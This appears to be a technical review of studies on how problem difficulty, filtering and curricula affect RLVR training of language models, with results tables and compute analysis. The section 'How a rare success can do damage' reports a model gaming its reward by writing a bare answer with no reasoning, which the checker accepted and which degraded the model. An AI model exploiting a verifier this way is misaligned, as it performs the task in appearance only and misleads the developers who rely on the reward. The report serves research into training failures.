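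*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* shows the effect of removing occasionally solved problems from a hard training set. Its hard@1, hard@2, hard@4 and hard@8 sets contain the MATH problems that the starting model failed on its first one, two, four or eight attempts, respectively. Easy@8 contains the problems it solved on all eight attempts. The scores are average pass@1 (%) over five mathematics benchmarks.

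| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Full dataset | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy@8 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium@8 | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard@1 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Hard@2 | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Hard@4 | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Hard@8 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

For both Qwen models, the score falls with each stricter definition of "hard". Hard@1 is roughly as useful as easy@8, while training on hard@8 leaves the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse than before. So whether hard problems are more useful than easy ones can depend on how many unsolved problems the hard set includes. The DeepSeek model gained nothing from any of these sets, so its results cannot show which difficulty is best.

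*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) found a similar limit on GSM8K. Moving from medium to moderately harder problems raised accuracy from 64.5% to 65.9%, averaged over three runs, but even harder problems lowered it to 64.1%.

### Does the best set leave out easy problems?

The main text of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* defines medium@8 in these experiments as every problem with at least one correct rollout in eight. Under this definition, the high score of medium@8 doesn't show that training should concentrate on medium problems, because the set includes the easy problems and leaves out only those the model never solved. An appendix gives a narrower definition, which also excludes problems solved all eight times.

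The case for dropping easy problems is weak under both definitions. Under the broader one, the best set contains all the easy problems. Under the narrower one, adding easy problems to medium ones would have helped, because in another of the paper's experiments the two together beat both medium problems alone and the full dataset.

Medium@8's advantage over the full dataset is also small, at 0.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.0 for the larger one. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there adds 0.7 points to the average. Each model solved exactly one more AIME problem with Medium@8 than with the full dataset. Without AIME, the smaller model does slightly better with the full dataset. The experiment is stronger evidence that leaving out never-solved problems does no harm than that it improves accuracy.

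### Training on one problem

The same researchers tested what a single problem contributes by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, copying it to fill the batch. They picked ten problems each from the easy, medium and hard groups. Before training, the model averaged 31.1% on the five benchmarks.

| Problem used for training | Mean score of ten runs (%) | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
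| Easy@8 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| Medium@8 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Hard@8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

On average, training on one easy problem gave the model about 60% of the improvement it got from training on the full dataset. This result supports both hypotheses about easy problems. The model clearly had something to learn from them, which supports the signal-loss hypothesis, but if one problem gives so much of the improvement, thousands more must be largely redundant.

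Much of what the model learned probably applied to other problems too. On the Minerva benchmark, its score rose from 16.2% to an average of 24.1% after training on one easy problem, about the same as after training on the full dataset (23.9%). A general habit, such as finishing a solution and stating the answer clearly, would explain this better than new mathematical knowledge. By contrast, *DRIVE* (2025) reports that training on one competitive programming problem had almost no effect on performance on others.

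The easy and medium problems in these runs also overlapped in difficulty. The easy ones started with pass rates between 0.70 and 0.88, and the medium ones between 0.59 and 0.81, so their similar results are unsurprising. These pass rates also help explain why easy problems did better here than in the runs by Pikus and colleagues. The easy problems were selected because the model had solved them in eight rollouts out of eight, but it still failed them about a fifth of the time, so many groups contained both correct and incorrect rollouts. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the narrow range just below p = 1, where Kim and colleagues studied problems solved 31 times in 32.

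### How a rare success can do damage

Results vary far more when the model is trained on a single hard problem. The best of the ten problems improved the model more than the full dataset did, while others made it much worse. On three of the ten, the model never found a correct answer and changed little. The problems that made it much worse were ones on which its reward rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%.

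In one case, a geometry problem required several steps of reasoning about angles, but the model sometimes got the right answer by writing "40" with no reasoning. The checking program rewarded the guess, and GRPO amplifies such a success when it is the only correct rollout in a group of eight, giving it an advantage of +2.65. Over 58 steps of training on this problem, the model's average solution length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

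Errors in the data can have a similar effect. One word problem asks for the total cost of pills over 14 days, but its answer key gives the cost for one day, so a model gets a reward for misreading the question rather than for reasoning correctly. Selecting problems that a model never solves tends to pick out such errors, so a "hard" set can also be lower in quality.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many patterns, only a few of them active at once. Easy problems mainly strengthened patterns linked to direct calculation and short answers. Medium problems strengthened patterns linked to steps such as substituting and simplifying. In the single-problem runs, hard problems strengthened patterns for filler words such as "therefore" and "is". This fits the shortcut explanation, although the words that activate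 a pattern are only a rough guide to what it does.

A further experiment suggests that hard problems often fail to help because models rarely solve them, not because their content is useless. The researchers rewrote each unsolved problem by hiding one of its numbers, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 36.9% after training on the rewritten problems, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. But one problem could be rewritten into many, so some of the improvement may come from having more problems.

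### Do small models need the hardest problems?

Yadav and colleagues compared training on all five MATH levels with training on levels 1 to 3. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of removing hard problems from a mixture, not the effect of training on hard problems alone. The problems came from four branches of mathematics. Reinforcement learning used four rollouts per problem and followed a short phase of imitating example solutions. The table shows accuracy (%) on 2,680 test problems from all five levels.

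| Qwen2.5 model | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| 3 billion | 47.0 | 46.9 |

The two smaller models did better when trained without levels 4 and 5, even though they took only about 45% as many training steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on the levels left out of training, with an accuracy of 29.0% instead of 24.9% on level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% on level 5.

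To check whether the improvement came from the shorter run rather than the difficulty of the problems, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample of all five levels, equal in size to the set of levels 1 to 3. The model trained on this sample did worse than the one trained on the full dataset, so the shorter run does not explain the improvement. However, the 1.8-point improvement for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is small enough to be chance.

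The reward may explain part of the harm from hard problems. Correct answers earned more at higher levels, but this matters little in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation mostly cancels a factor that all rollouts for a problem share. The penalties matter more, because a wrong answer to a level 5 problem lost 2.3 points and one that the program could not read lost 6. A group with no correct answer could still have unequal rewards and change the model, unlike in training with rewards of 0 and 1. After training on all levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unreadable answers to 18% of level 5 problems. At that rate, more than half of groups of four would contain both readable and unreadable answers. Many updates on hard problems may therefore have taught the model to finish within the 768-token limit rather than to find the right answer.

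Models trained on GSM8K did even better on MATH problems with numerical answers. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K-trained model scored 44.6%, compared with 39.4% after training on MATH levels 1 to 3 and 39.0% after training on all five levels. With 3 billion, the scores were 54.1%, 50.4% and 51.2%, in the same order. For the smallest model, the paper's overall score contradicts its breakdown by subject. The GSM8K runs also used a higher learning rate, twice as many passes through the data and a different reward, so easier problems are only one possible reason for the better scores.

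### Does practice on easy problems reduce coverage?

Most of these experiments measure ordinary accuracy. Yu, Jang and Yu also measured pass@256, and found that the two can move in opposite directions. They trained on problems with 9 to 11 correct solutions out of 12 (easy), 5 to 8 (medium) or 1 to 4 (hard), using groups of 4, 8 or 16 rollouts. Larger groups slightly raised average accuracy for all three training sets. But pass@256 fell with larger groups after training on easy problems, rose after training on hard ones, and peaked at groups of eight after training on medium ones.

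Yu, Jang and Yu conclude that extra correct solutions to easy problems make a model rely on familiar methods and neglect others that harder problems need. This agrees with the loss of coverage Nguyen and colleagues found after training on easy problems. Yu, Jang and Yu had removed never-solved problems and made the sets equal in size, so neither factor can explain their result.

But changing the group size also changed the number of updates. Each batch had 256 rollouts, so it held 16 problems with groups of 16 and 64 problems with groups of four. Five passes through 1,400 problems therefore took about 440 updates with groups of 16 and about 110 with groups of four. The model may have lost coverage because it trained on easy problems for more updates, rather than because it saw more solutions to each one. Either way, prolonged practice on easy problems appears to reduce coverage, and ordinary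 accuracy does not show this loss.

### Which disagreements remain?

The three main studies seem to contradict one another about which problems are most useful because they define difficulty differently. The "hard" problems that helped in GSM8K were ones the models could learn to solve, while the "hard" problems that did harm in MATH were mostly beyond the models' ability. The "easy" levels that suited small models included many problems those models often failed.

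It is less clear whether mixing difficulties helps. Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B did 7 points better on GSM8K when Pikus and colleagues left out the problems with pass rates of 25% or more. But the Qwen2.5-Math models scored at least 3.6 points higher when trained on the full MATH dataset than on any set of only failed problems. Batch size could explain the difference, because an easy problem takes up a whole update when each update uses one problem, but only a small part of a batch of 128. Bauer and colleagues found that, on counting, graph and spatial puzzles, training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems needed as little as a fifth as many examples as training on easy problems alone. But their test problems had the same mixture of difficulties, which gave mixed training an advantage.

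Studies also disagree about whether practice on easy problems helps with hard ones. Bauer and colleagues found that it did, as did Yadav and colleagues for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *POPE* (2026), adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard ones, but pass@32 then levelled off lower than with training on the hard problems alone. The disagreement may again come from differences between the hard problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve some of the problems that people had labelled level 5, and got one in eight right after training on all levels. The hard problems in *POPE* often gave no reward at all, so the model had to discover a solution and not just become more reliable.

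Outside mathematics, *Chart-RL* (2026) reports a clear advantage for hard tasks when training models to answer questions about charts. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, and accuracy during that training soon levelled off at around 90%. Training on hard tasks started at about 20% accuracy and raised the scores by 17% and 12%. If all the hard tasks are equally difficult, a starting accuracy of 20% means that 83% of groups of eight rollouts contain both right and wrong answers, so these tasks were hard in the same sense as the hard problems that helped on GSM8K.

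## Does filtering out easy problems save compute?

When Pikus and colleagues trained on easy problems alone, most groups were all correct, so their rollouts were wasted. Filtering easy problems out of ordinary training is meant to avoid this waste. How much compute it saves depends largely on whether the problems are removed before or after the model writes its solutions.

### Four filters

The simplest filter is applied before training starts. A model attempts every problem several times, and the developer removes those whose pass rate reaches a fixed threshold. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this filter for reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. An earlier model with 7 billion parameters attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and they removed every problem it solved at least 75% of the time, which cut the set from 49,000 problems to 14,000.

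The measurement took about 784,000 rollouts, equivalent to about 770 training steps with 128 problems and eight rollouts each, while the 8-billion-parameter models needed about 500 steps to reach 90% on AIME 2024. But many runs can share one measurement, and Wang and colleagues used the same problem set for all their mathematics runs. A bigger drawback is that the filter cannot remove problems that become easy during training.

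A trainer can also drop zero-variance groups from the loss. The model still writes all its rollouts and the program still checks them, but the trainer averages the loss over the mixed groups only. This removes no reward signal, because the dropped groups had advantages of zero, but it does change the average. If 60% of the groups in a batch have zero variance, dividing by the number of mixed groups instead of all groups makes the gradient 2.5 times as large, before the optimizer rescales it.

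Dynamic sampling replaces the dropped groups. The objective in *DAPO* requires each group to have at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, so before each model update, the trainer keeps drawing new problems until such groups fill the batch.

Finally, a trainer can record each problem's pass rate and permanently remove a problem once the model has mastered it. Khatri and colleagues set the threshold at a pass rate of 0.9 and call the rule "No-Positive-Resampling".

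| Filter | When it acts | Effect on generation | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Before training | Fewer wasted rollouts, after a one-off measurement | Fewer wasted rollouts to process |
| Dropping zero-variance groups from the loss | After generation | None | Fewer rollouts to process |
| Dynamic sampling | After generation | More rollouts per update | A full batch of mixed groups |
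| Permanent removal | Before generation, once the model has mastered a problem | Fewer wasted rollouts | Fewer wasted rollouts to process |

### What a mixed group costs

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, work out how many rollouts it takes to get both a correct and a wrong answer to one problem. With probability p the first rollout is correct, and the model then needs another 1/(1−p) rollouts on average to produce a wrong one. With probability 1−p the first rollout is wrong, and it needs another 1/p to produce a correct one. Counting the first rollout as well, the expected total is

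$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

This is another form of Li and colleagues' formula. The number of rollouts rises from 3 at p = 0.5 to 100 at p = 0.99. A hard problem at p = 0.1 takes as many rollouts as an easy one at p = 0.9.

Xu and Ding present the formula as the compute needed for dynamic sampling, but it describes a trainer that keeps sampling the same problem until the answers differ. *DAPO* moves to another problem after one unmixed group, so the compute it needs depends on the whole pool of problems. If a share m of all groups is mixed, the trainer has to generate 1/m groups on average for each one it keeps.

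Suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have 0.97. With eight rollouts per problem, 60% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers, so *DAPO*'s method generates an average of 1.7 groups for each one it keeps. A trainer that kept drawing groups for each problem until one was mixed would generate 2.8, because each easy problem would take an average of 4.6. *DAPO*'s method generates fewer because it moves on to another problem when a group isn't mixed, so only 18% of the groups it keeps come from the easy half.

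Dynamic sampling puts more mixed groups into each update than plain GRPO does, but it leaves the relative weights of easy and medium problems unchanged. Plain GRPO therefore has the same bias towards a narrow band of medium problems that *Reinforce-Ada* criticizes in dynamic sampling.

### Why curves per update can mislead

Researchers usually plot accuracy against training steps. Xu and Ding warn that with dynamic sampling, these steps count updates, and each update normally takes several rounds of sampling, for example five. In their GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, the share of rollouts in zero-variance groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. At those rates, dynamic sampling would need 2.5 times as many rollouts per update at the start and more than five times as many at the end.

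A run with dynamic sampling might reach some accuracy after 200 updates, while plain GRPO needs 500. On a plot of accuracy against updates, dynamic sampling looks 2.5 times as fast. But if it generates four batches of rollouts per update and plain GRPO generates one, it has used 800 batches, compared with 500 for plain GRPO. The plot becomes more misleading later in training, because the number of discarded groups grows as the model improves.

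Rollouts are only part of the cost, because discarded groups skip the update. Let a plain GRPO step take one unit of time, with a share f spent on generation, and assume that time is proportional to the number of rollouts. With a share m of mixed groups, the time per update is

$$\text{dynamic sampling: } \frac{f}{m} + (1-f), \qquad \text{dropping from the loss: } f + (1-f)\,m.$$

If generation takes half of the time and 40% of groups are mixed, an update takes 1.75 units of time with dynamic sampling and 0.7 units if the useless groups are simply dropped. But the shorter update contains only 40% as many mixed groups, and 0.7/0.4 is also 1.75. The two methods always take the same time per mixed group, so dynamic sampling saves no compute. It does give larger batches of a constant size.

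Khatri and colleagues similarly describe the effect of dynamic sampling as close to that of a larger batch. In their system, each processor that generated rollouts had to fill a fixed share of the batch, so one that drew many easy or impossible problems could delay the others. When they compared their recipe with *DAPO*, they replaced dynamic sampling with a starting batch of 80 problems instead of 48 and dropped the groups whose rollouts all received the same reward. More than 768 of the 1,280 rollouts remained, so more than 60% of the groups had mixed rewards.

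Skipping easy problems before generation can save more. If 40% of groups are all correct, 20% are all wrong and 40% are mixed, getting one mixed group takes an average of 2.5 groups of rollouts. A perfect filter for the all-correct groups would lower this to 1.5, a saving of 40%. In general, the saving equals the share of all-correct groups, so it is close to zero early in a run if almost every wasted group is all wrong.

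No real filter is perfect, because the trainer doesn't know how a group will turn out. If a problem has a pass rate of p = 0.9 and its last eight rollouts were all correct, the next group of eight still has a 57% chance of being mixed. Some methods therefore try to predict pass rates before sampling instead of relying on the last result.

The evidence that dynamic sampling improves accuracy is mixed. *DAPO* reached 50 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, but dynamic sampling was only one of the four new techniques it used. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of filtering stabilized training and improved results on instruction-following tasks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy with groups of eight. That result may not apply, because the paper describes dynamic sampling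 as removing individual correct responses from a group, which is not *DAPO*'s method. Researchers still build on the technique. For example, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines it with larger advantages for correct answers to hard problems.

### Removing easy problems, hard problems or both

Dynamic sampling removes both the easiest and the hardest problems, so it cannot show the effect of removing only the easy ones. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions, then ran 256 GRPO updates, each with 16 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. They kept a problem's group of rollouts only if its pass rate was within set limits, and generated more groups until they had 16 for the update. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics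 benchmarks.

| Groups removed | Pass rates kept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 26.3 |
| Easy only | Below 1 | 24.2 |
| Easy only | Below 0.8 | 24.8 |
| Easy only | Below 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Hard only | Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Hard only | Above 0.2 | 25.9 |
| Hard only | Above 0.4 | 23.8 |
| Both | Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Both | 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Both | 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
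| Both | 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The individual scores for the filter that keeps everything between 0 and 1 average 28.1, so the printed 27.3 may be a slip.)

All five two-sided filters did better than all six one-sided ones. If the type of filter made no difference, a split this clean would have a 1 in 462 chance of occurring, so this part of the result is fairly solid. The comparison with unfiltered training is less solid because it depends on a single run.

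It is unclear why the one-sided filters did worse than no filter. Removing only all-correct groups and refilling the batch raises the share of mixed groups, so each update should contain a little more signal. One possible reason is that the reward also included points for correct formatting and for answering in English, so a group with eight right answers could still teach the model something about format. Chance alone may also explain the 2.1-point drop, most of which came from AMC, a small benchmark of competition problems where accuracy fell from 30.1% to 22.8%.

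The experiment doesn't support dropping easy problems alone, because the benefit came from concentrating on medium problems, which meant removing hard ones too. Much of the benefit also came from removing groups that carried some signal. When Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 39.6% without a filter, 39.9% after removing only the zero-variance groups, and 41.8% when they kept only pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. This fits the signal-efficiency hypothesis in one respect, since the model learned more from the replacements than from the groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers that they replaced.

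The gains varied by difficulty level. On MATH-500, the smaller model solved 79% of level 3 problems when trained with the 0.3 to 0.7 filter and 71% when trained without a filter. On level 4, it solved 55% with the filter and 48% without. On level 1, the easiest, it solved 36 of 43 problems with the filter and 38 without, a difference too small to mean much.

### How long did the stricter filters take?

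Every run had the same number of updates, so the stricter filters used more rollouts. When a problem's pass rate is exactly 0.5, between 40% and 60% of 16 rollouts are correct only 55% of the time, so a trainer with those limits discards nearly half the groups from even the most suitable problems. A problem with a pass rate of 0.8 gets through the wider 0.3 to 0.7 filter about 20% of the time.

Bae and colleagues plotted accuracy on held-out problems against running time. With the strictest filter, the model passed plain GRPO's best result in under half as many updates, but filling the batches took so long that training could take longer overall. They report that two-sided filtering still beat plain GRPO's best result in less time. Their system saved time by generating many groups in parallel and cancelling the unfinished ones once the batch was full. Cancelling them may favour problems with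 short solutions, because their groups finish first.

They also tried filtering before training, which adds no rollouts to the run itself. With pass-rate limits of 0.2 and 0.8, selecting problems by the starting model's own pass rates gave 26.3% accuracy, no better than training without a filter. Using pass rates from the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead gave 28.4%. Filtering during training with the same limits gave 29.8%, so the better fixed selection achieved 60% of the gain over no filter without the extra sampling.

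A larger model may be better for selecting problems because its pass rates resemble those that the smaller model reaches later. Bae and colleagues found that the problems chosen during training stayed at a pass rate of around 0.5 for the current model, but later batches would have been increasingly hard for the starting model. Selecting problems by the starting model's pass rates would have missed many of those in the later batches.

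Their theoretical argument for medium problems is weaker than their experiments. It concerns the KL divergence between the starting model and the best possible model when training penalizes movement away from the start with strength β. For a problem with pass rate p, the exact value is

$$D = \log\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

Bae and colleagues state that D is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, a bound that is largest at p = 0.5. But their proof assumes that β is large, and at p = 0.5 the claimed lower bound exceeds the exact value for every β. With β = 0.1, the value Pikus and colleagues used, D is 6.7 at p = 0.1, 4.3 at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.9. Easy problems still have the lowest D, but hard ones have a higher D than medium ones. D also measures how far the model has to move, which is only weak evidence of how fast training will move it.

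### Does a filter raise the ceiling or only the speed?

Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, including generation time, so their curves reflect the compute spent on discarded rollouts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier, in which A is the ceiling and B and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe efficiency.

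For their finished recipe, ScaleRL, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was 2,542 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model makes half of its total gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% by twice that amount and 97% by 16,000 GPU-hours.

The higher ceiling after permanent removal came from an early test that added each filter separately to a simpler baseline. Dropping zero-variance groups from the loss also raised the ceiling, A, which is surprising because those groups carry no reward signal. This second gain presumably came from the change in how the trainer averages the loss.

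These early runs lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits usually left out the first 1,500. If the baseline had followed the same curve as the finished recipe, it would have made about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings are therefore extrapolations from runs that were still improving.

Khatri and colleagues later ran the complete recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours and repeated it with one component changed at a time. Putting the zero-variance groups back into the loss changed the ceiling, A, by no more than 0.02. A varied by about as much across three repeats of the same recipe, so the comparison did not reproduce the higher ceiling from the early run.

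They don't list the rule that removes easy problems among the components in these longer tests, so the only evidence for its effect on the ceiling comes from the shorter experiment. Their summary also includes data curricula among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

Of their 80 processors, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model, so the two filters should save different kinds of work. Dropping groups from the loss reduces the time spent on updates, while skipping a problem altogether also reduces the time spent generating rollouts.

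When the estimate of the pass rate is noisy, permanent removal can discard problems the model still sometimes fails. With 16 rollouts, a problem reaches the threshold of 0.9 if the model solves it at least 15 times. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 14% chance of this on each visit. If a single visit is enough for removal, the problem has a 37% chance of being removed within three visits, although the model still fails it one time in five. After that, the trainer gets no more results on the problem that could reveal the mistake. But one pass through the data took about 1,000 updates, so this risk builds up slowly.

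### Letting a few easy problems back in

After each pass through the data, Wang and colleagues remove the problems that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. They then return each hard problem with 10% probability, since the model may have learned to solve it, and each easy problem with 1% probability, in case the model has forgotten how. With this filter, about 90% of the training samples carry a useful signal.

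The filter needs no extra rollouts because it reuses results from earlier training. If 90% of the groups it leaves are mixed, the model generates about 1.1 groups for each mixed one, whereas dynamic sampling needs five when only 20% are mixed. Wang and colleagues describe their filter as the more efficient alternative for this reason. However, the filter relies on older results. With 14,000 problems and 128 per batch, one pass through the data takes about 110 updates, and the model can change a good deal in that time.

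The filter also removes many problems that the model has not fully mastered. A problem at p = 0.9 has a 43% chance of being solved in all eight rollouts in a given pass. If the draw that returns removed problems is repeated after every pass, a problem removed after the first has a 4% chance of returning in the next four, which is about as long as these runs last. Removal is therefore close to permanent for any single problem, although the rule returns a small sample on each pass, about 50 problems if 5,000 have been removed.

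Wang and colleagues report that filtering made accuracy much more stable, especially late in training, when the model solves more of the problems on every attempt, but they give no comparison without the filter or without the 1% rule. The mathematics stage as a whole raised AIME 2025 accuracy by 6.7 to 7.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter models and by 1.0 point for the larger one, but it also trained them to write longer solutions. The decision to filter, like the similar filtering passes in the ZAYA1-8B report of 2026, is evidence of what developers find practical.

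### Which problems are easy enough to drop?

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked instead where additional rollouts are worth the compute. They divided a fixed rollout budget among problems per batch, rollouts per problem and the number of updates. Their "easy" set had 6,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 30% to 60% of 16 attempts, and their "hard" set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. The easy set would count as medium difficulty in most other studies.

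The best number of rollouts per problem (the group size) grew with the compute budget, up to a limit. With 32 problems per batch, it levelled off at 512 on the easy set and at a smaller size on the hard set, where many rollouts went to problems that the model never solved. Large groups mainly raised the share of problems that the model solved in all four attempts on the easy set, and the share that it solved at least once on the hard set.

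Cutting rollouts for problems this easy would save compute but reduce reliability. On the easy set, varying the group size changed the held-out score by 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for varying the number of problems per batch.

Cheng and colleagues tested the zero-variance filter on the hard set but left it out of their final recipe. The loss in that test also included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, which act on a group even when its advantages are all zero. These two terms destabilized training. Filtering the zero-variance groups out of them reduced the instability, but removing both terms worked better. The filter's value therefore depends partly on what else is in the loss.

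They also trained on three mixtures of 5,000 problems each. The first contained only hard problems, which the model never solved in 128 attempts. The second was half hard problems and half easy ones (pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6). The third replaced half of the easy problems with "very easy" ones (pass rates of 0.6 to 0.9). Training on hard problems alone made the model much worse at easy and very easy ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this and lowered accuracy on hard problems only slightly. Adding very easy problems did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy on both easy and hard problems.

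Cheng and colleagues describe this as the effect of adding very easy data. But the total stayed at 5,000 problems, so the number of easy problems also fell from 2,500 to 1,250. The result shows that problems solved 60% to 90% of the time were less useful than those solved 30% to 60% of the time. Testing whether the very easy problems do any harm would require adding them without removing the others.

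## Can a curriculum keep problems at a useful difficulty?

A filter selects which problems the model trains on, while a curriculum also controls when. Easy problems may help early in training, when the model can solve little else, and become redundant later, so both hypotheses about them could be right at different times.

### Fixed order or adaptive selection?

The simplest curriculum orders the problems once, from easy to hard. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so it almost never gets a reward. If it first masters one-step problems, then two-step ones, and so on, it needs only about two attempts per success at each stage. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* proves that, under certain conditions, such a curriculum reduces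 the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on number puzzles, block-stacking tasks and MATH, a curriculum generally did better than using GRPO directly.

Easy problems are essential in this argument, but only until the model has mastered them. The argument also assumes that hard problems build on easy ones, which is less certain in an ordinary training set. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compares an easy-to-hard order with a mixed schedule and a random order. The easy-to-hard order was best on Sudoku, with 20.5% accuracy against 19.0% for the mixed schedule and 16.4% for the random order. On iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems, the mixed schedule was best, with 39.0% against 35.0% for easy-to-hard. On programming tasks, the random order was best, with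 60.7% against 58.0%. The difficulty labels for programming came from a GPT model's pass rates, so they may not have matched the problems' difficulty for the model being trained.

Some curricula rank problems by difficulty in a fixed order but adjust the pace to the model's progress. *AdaCuRL* (2025) ranks problems by how often the starting model solves them in five attempts and introduces harder ones once the average reward is high enough. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar method, AdaRFT, which takes its difficulty scores from a reference model. AdaRFT trains on the problems closest to a target difficulty and raises or lowers the target to keep the success rate near a chosen value. Neither method updates its ranking, although some problems become easy much sooner than others.

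Fully adaptive selection estimates the current model's pass rate on each problem and favours problems near p = 0.5. This produces an easy-to-hard order without anyone specifying it. In *Beyond Normalization* (2026), the average difficulty of the selected problems rose throughout training with adaptive selection and stayed constant without it. The adaptive run used 10,695 distinct problems, compared with 11,962 in the other run, so it still covered most of the problems.

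To select problems this way, the trainer has to know how difficult they currently are for the model. Baroian and Berger call the work of finding out a "measurement tax", and the main methods differ mostly in how they do that work.

### Screening with a few rollouts

*SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides generation into two stages. The model first writes four to eight rollouts for a problem. If all are correct or all are wrong, the trainer moves on to another problem. Otherwise the model writes the remaining rollouts, up to a total of 24, and the update uses all of them. If the first stage uses four rollouts, a problem the model always solves takes four rollouts instead of 24. The trainer runs the second stage for one batch together with the first stage for the next, so it calls the generation software only once per update.

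Zhang and colleagues measured how long two Qwen2.5-Math models took to reach set accuracies on four tests, counting all elapsed time except validation and saving the model. Two-stage sampling was 3.3 times as fast on average, with individual results between 1.1 and 6.1 times. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to 45% accuracy on one held-out set took 3.6 hours instead of 13.5. The speed-up was about threefold even over *DAPO*, which already discards unmixed groups, but only after generating them in full.

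Zhang and colleagues warned in a notice dated September 5, 2025, that they are investigating an issue in the preprint and that these results may change. The time to first reach a target is also a noisy measure on small tests such as AIME, and it does not show which method ends up more accurate.

Much of the saving probably came from hard problems. In 50 attempts at each of 1,000 training problems, the smaller model never solved 34% and the larger one never solved 26%. For an easy problem that the model sometimes fails, screening doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed per mixed group. At a pass rate of 0.9, a full group of 24 is mixed 92% of the time, so getting a mixed group takes about 26 rollouts on average. With screening it takes about 32, because only 34% of four-rollout screens are mixed. The method gains by skipping such problems and using the rollouts on harder ones. When the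 researchers used eight screening rollouts instead of four, more problems with extreme pass rates got through and accuracy rose more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues justify this choice with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a problem's gradient, its squared expected length divided by its variance. They prove that for pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4, N rollouts give

$$\text{SNR} < 4N\,p(1-p).$$

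The guarantee of progress from a single step disappears when the ratio falls to 1. With 24 rollouts, the upper bound on the ratio is 8.6 at p = 0.9 and drops below 1 only when p is above about 0.99. The true ratio may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem alone does not show that problems with p = 0.9 waste updates.

### Predicting difficulty

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCL, a method that selects problems without generating rollouts to screen them. PCL trains a value model alongside the main model to predict the main model's current pass rate on each problem, then selects problems with a predicted pass rate of about 0.5. Training and running the value model takes additional compute.

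PCL identified medium-difficulty problems 12.1 times as fast as filtering with rollouts on MATH, and 16.9 times as fast on DeepScaleR, another mathematics dataset. These speedups are only for selecting problems. If filtering took half of all training time, a 12.1-fold speedup would make the whole run about 1.8 times as fast. For complete runs, Gao and colleagues report that PCL either reached the highest performance or took much less time to reach comparable performance.

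In a separate test, *HeaPA* (2026) reports that a PCL-style curriculum averaged 50.3% accuracy on one dataset, clearly beating GRPO and matching *Reinforce-Ada*. On a second dataset, it reached 43.5%, against 43.8% for *Reinforce-Ada*. This version used the main model to estimate difficulty, so the result supports choosing medium problems more than it supports using a separate value model.

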